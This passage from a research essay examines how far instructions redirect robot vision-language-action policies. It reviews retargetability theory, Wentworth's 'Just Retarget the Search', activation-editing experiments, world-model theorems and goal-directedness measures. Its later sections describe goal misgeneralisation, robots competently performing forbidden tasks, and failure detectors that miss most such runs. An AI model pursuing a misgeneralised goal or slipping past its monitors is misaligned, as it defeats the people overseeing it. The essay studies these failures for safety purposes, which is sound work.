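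These figures count wordings, and one task can have many. They also leave out private collections such as Physical Intelligence's own. Steerable Policies show that part of the shortage is in the labels, since new descriptions of old recordings made the robot much easier to direct. But relabelling can't supply a peeling movement that no operator ever made, whereas a language model's pretraining text already contains examples of most kinds of writing that people ask for. The likeness to prompting is therefore real but uneven:

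| Feature of prompting | What trained robot policies do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerating rewording | Follow many paraphrases, but a stray remark can lead to the wrong behaviour | Much weaker than in chatbots |
| Using background knowledge | Keep simple concepts such as colour; often lose the use of richer knowledge unless training protects it | A real likeness, and the best supported |
| Combining known skills | Do well with step-by-step commands, less reliably with one overall request | Partial |
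| Learning from examples in the prompt | Ordinary policies don't; a language model directing them can, as can policies built to take demonstrations | Mostly absent from the policy itself |
| Questioning or refusing | Usually act anyway; extra training can add replies | Absent by default |

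## How far an instruction can redirect these systems

A robot policy can do many different things on request, even if it is much less flexible than a chatbot. This doesn't show that it works towards whatever outcome the user names, because a system's behaviour can change with its input even if the system isn't pursuing anything.

### Redirection without optimisation

Turner and Tadepalli's test for retargetability from outcomes A to outcomes B comes down to a condition that one fixed reshuffling φ of the input must meet for every setting θ:

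if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), then p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ)

Here p is the probability of each set of outcomes. For a robot arm, θ can be the instruction, A the outcomes where the carrot is on the plate, and B the outcomes where the knife is on the plate. φ then swaps the words "carrot" and "knife" in the instruction. A lookup table that stores one movement for each sentence passes this test without predicting the results of any movement.

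Even a procedure that ignores its input can meet the condition. In Turner and Tadepalli's Pac-Man example, the character either dies (A) or reaches a cherry or an apple (B). A player that picks one of the three endings at random reaches fruit two times in three, whatever the setting. Death is never more likely than fruit, so the condition holds trivially.

The definition is this broad because Turner and Tadepalli use it to count settings. If a procedure has n suitable reshufflings that never produce the same result twice, at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. They use this to argue that if developers can direct a training process toward many different rewards, it will tend to produce agents that keep their options open. Every reshuffled setting counts equally, so the result has little bearing on how a robot responds to the instructions people actually type.

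### Twenty tasks from eight demonstrations

Counting tasks makes it easier to judge how much an instruction can change. Suppose a table holds five objects (a carrot, a knife, a cup, a sponge and a spoon) and four destinations (a plate, a bowl, a tray and a bin). If each task is to move one object to one destination, there are 20 tasks. Operators demonstrate eight of them, which together include every object and every destination.

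A lookup policy can perform only the eight demonstrated tasks. If nobody demonstrated putting the sponge on the tray, it might respond to that request by putting the sponge in the bowl. A grounded policy finds the named object and destination separately, so it can perform all 20 tasks. Coverage can be measured by dividing the number of tasks a policy completes by the number that are feasible. Calculating it separately for the 12 new tasks shows how far the policy goes beyond its demonstrations.

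| Policy, with flawless movements | Tasks completed | Coverage | Coverage of new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the words and always does one demonstrated task | 1 of 20 | 5% | 0% |
| Lookup | 8 of 20 | 40% | 0% |
| Grounded | 20 of 20 | 100% | 100% |

A real policy sometimes fails, so its coverage can be defined as its average success rate across tasks. By this measure, π0.5 covered about 21% of Hou and Zhao's new LIBERO tasks.

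The scenes need to vary too. If the five objects swap places at random and the lookup policy always reaches for the named object's old position, the object will be there one time in five. The policy's coverage then falls from 40% to 8%, plus any lucky successes. The choice of demonstrations also matters, because if the eight tasks combined only four objects with two destinations, the grounded policy would need earlier training on images and text to identify the rest.

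Success on every pairing of object and destination still wouldn't show that a policy searches for a plan. The grounded policy could consist of five ways of finding an object and four ways of finding a destination, always used in the same order. A better test would be to put the cup on the plate where the carrot should go, provided that no training recording shows anyone clearing a plate. A policy that worked out the consequences of its actions would move the cup first.

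### Retargeting an internal search

John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed controlling AI systems with a method he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the system, which takes in a goal and returns a plan, much as route-finding software can plan a route to any destination. It also assumes that the system has an internal concept of what its developers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends. Developers would locate both and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its target.

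One commenter on the post doubted that trained systems will work this way, because search is slow compared with rules of thumb. Another pointed out that the rules that make a search fast may suit only one goal. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, relies on estimates of who is winning, which would be useless if someone asked it to maximise its number of pawns. Wentworth replied that many such rules depend on the environment instead of the goal. In a maze, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination. *Searching for Search*, another essay from 2022, argues that it isn't clear what counts as a search process, so it may also be hard to recognise one inside a network.

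The closest experiment on a robot policy is in Srivastava and Aqlan's *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026). They used a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO's ten Goal tasks, which share one scene. To edit the model's representation of the task, they calculated how its internal state differs between two instructions when the images are the same, and added this difference to the instruction's tokens at layer 8. The robot did the other task in 12 of 18 runs, although the written instruction hadn't changed.

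Whether an edit redirected a run depended on its timing. Between layers 12 and 16, most of the information that determines the first action token moves from the instruction's tokens to the last token of the prompt. Fixed edits and one-off replacements at layers 12 to 20 redirected none of 158 runs. After these edits, the later action tokens could still draw on the unedited instruction. When Srivastava and Aqlan overwrote every action token at layer 24, they redirected 15 of 18 runs.

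This resembles the last step of Wentworth's proposal, but the replacement goals were all tasks from the training data. If the system only selects among learned behaviours, changing its selection would have the same effect. That would also explain how swapping internal states redirected π0.5. Neither experiment identified a search process.

Srivastava and Aqlan also changed the written instruction while the robot was moving. The robot followed the new instruction in 35% of 285 runs, stalled in 57% and completed some other goal in 8%. Switching always worked between some pairs of tasks and never between others, and it worked less often when the change came later. *RoboThink* (2026) also reports that a policy can follow a corrected instruction only from familiar states, not from the middle of the wrong task. An agent that planned from its current state should be able to switch tasks much more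 easily.

### Competence and models of the world

If a policy could reach a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour alone would prove that it had learned how its world works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved this under certain conditions. Their world model is an estimate of the probability P that action a in state s leads to state s′. They consider goals made of up to n subgoals in order, including either-or goals such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent must succeed at each goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Anyone who can observe its choices can then estimate P with an error of at most

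√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

The proof gives the agent choices between goals. For example, one goal might be to move left and then have at most k of n grasps succeed, and the other to move right and then have more than k succeed. A competent agent pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so its first move shows which outcome is more likely. Raising k until the agent's choice changes shows roughly how often a grasp works.

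If a grasp works half the time, an estimate of its success rate based on an optimal agent's choices is off by at most about 0.07 when the agent's goals have 101 subgoals. With two subgoals the bound is 0.71, which any estimate between 0 and 1 would satisfy. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that is optimal only for the immediate results of its next action needs no world model.

Present instruction-following policies don't meet the theorem's premises:

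| Premise | Robot policies |
|---|---|
| The world has finitely many states and fixed rules, and every state is reachable from every other | A rough approximation at best, since nobody can unpeel a carrot |
| The agent observes the whole state | Cameras miss hidden objects |
| The agent always makes the same choice in the same situation | Many policies start each movement from random noise |
| The agent is competent at every goal in a large set, including long and either-or goals | Policies often fail at new destinations and unfamiliar sequences, and their training instructions hardly ever pose such choices |

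*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirements for full observation and fixed choices, provided that δ is below one half, but the goals must concern the real state of the world. If they concern only what the agent observes, an optimal agent may not need a model of what lies behind its observations.

The competence premise is the most serious obstacle. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that acts only on its current state can't keep any fixed δ below 1 as goals get longer without limit. They therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time, such as whether a particular grasp lifts the carrot. In simulated worlds with 20 states, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models from agents that did well on average, even if they failed completely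 at some goals. Robot policies might therefore not need to meet the strict premise, but nobody has shown that the method works on them.

A policy that the theorem doesn't cover may still have learned something about how the world changes. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) trained simple networks to predict the difference between successive states from OpenVLA's internal activity. These networks predicted better than ones trained on the model's input representations. This is evidence that OpenVLA stores some information about change, but it doesn't show that the policy uses that information to plan. The theorem likewise proves that a world model exists without proving that the agent uses it.

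Developers are now deliberately adding world models to these systems. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) explains that standard policies start from models trained on still images and text, so they lack prior knowledge of how scenes change. One solution, used in π0.7, is to add a separate predictor that supplies images of future states. The system as a whole then contains a world model, even if the policy doesn't.

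### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps to predict what the system does. They imagine an agent that pursues a given goal with adjustable reliability, and choose the reliability that best predicts the real system's actions. The score is how much better this prediction is than a uniform guess:

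score = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/m) ) ]

Here π_β is the imagined agent, β is its reliability, m is the number of possible actions, and the sum runs over the system's decisions. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

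The same calculation can distinguish a lookup policy from a grounded one, but only in suitable scenes. Suppose the goal is for a robot to reach left or right to whichever object the user names. With the carrot and knife in their usual places, both policies score 0.69. If the objects swap places in half of the trials, the grounded policy still scores 0.69, but the lookup policy is right only half the time and scores 0. If the objects were swapped in every trial, the lookup policy would score 0.69 again, because the measure also counts consistently avoiding a target as goal-directed.

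The result also depends on which outcomes the researcher includes. The lookup policy scores 0.69 in every scene when measured against the goal of reaching the named object's old place. MacDermott and colleagues note that the variables must include the instruction, since it changes which outcome is the target. Recordings alone aren't enough to apply the measure to a robot policy, because it also requires running other policies in the same environment. A simulator such as LIBERO would allow this, but the calculation may be intractable for long sequences of continuous movements. MacDermott and colleagues' experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

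*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead compares an agent's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. On LIBERO-CF's spatial requests, π0.5 succeeded 24% of the time with the usual object present and 54% without it. If 54% is the best the policy could do and random movement would almost never succeed, its score is about 0.44. This figure is rough because removing the object also made the task easier.

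*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no such measure is objective, since each one depends on how well a chosen model fits the system. The lookup policy, for example, is either fully goal-directed or not at all, depending on the goal the researcher has in mind.

### Failing to act, or doing the wrong thing well

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways an agent can fail in unfamiliar conditions. It may stop doing anything sensible, or it may keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, which the paper calls goal misgeneralisation. The researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

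Most robot failures with changed instructions look more like the second kind. In the trials that Chen and colleagues labelled, for example, π0.5 usually repeated a familiar behaviour and seldom moved incoherently. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) classifies the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 tasks outside their fine-tuning data. For each policy, 72% of the failing instructions involved a misunderstood task or a wrong object. In most of the rest, the policy did roughly the right thing but moved by the wrong amount.

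The robot arms resemble Langosco and colleagues' agent only in part. Under that paper's formal definition, pursuing a goal must explain the behaviour better than following a fixed rule. The agent found its way through levels it had never encountered, whereas the arms were mostly repeating movements in familiar scenes. A rule such as "reach for the old place and close on whatever is there" predicts many of the arms' errors as well as a mistaken goal would. A better test would be to block the usual path to the wrong object, since an agent pursuing that object should look for another way round. OpenVLA also mostly stalled when instructions changed midway, which is a failure to act rather than pursuit of a wrong goal.

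Prohibitions produced the clearest cases of a robot competently performing the wrong task. When Srivastava and Aqlan gave OpenVLA instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", it performed the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. The word "not" was easy to detect in the network's internal state, but it had no measurable effect on which task the robot performed. None of the ten instructions used for fine-tuning contained a negation.

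Ordinary failure detectors are poorly suited to catching a robot that does what it was told not to do, because the robot is succeeding at a task. One detector based on the policy's uncertainty flagged only 21% of the forbidden runs. Srivastava and Aqlan recommend enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction, for example with separate software that checks what the robot is about to do.
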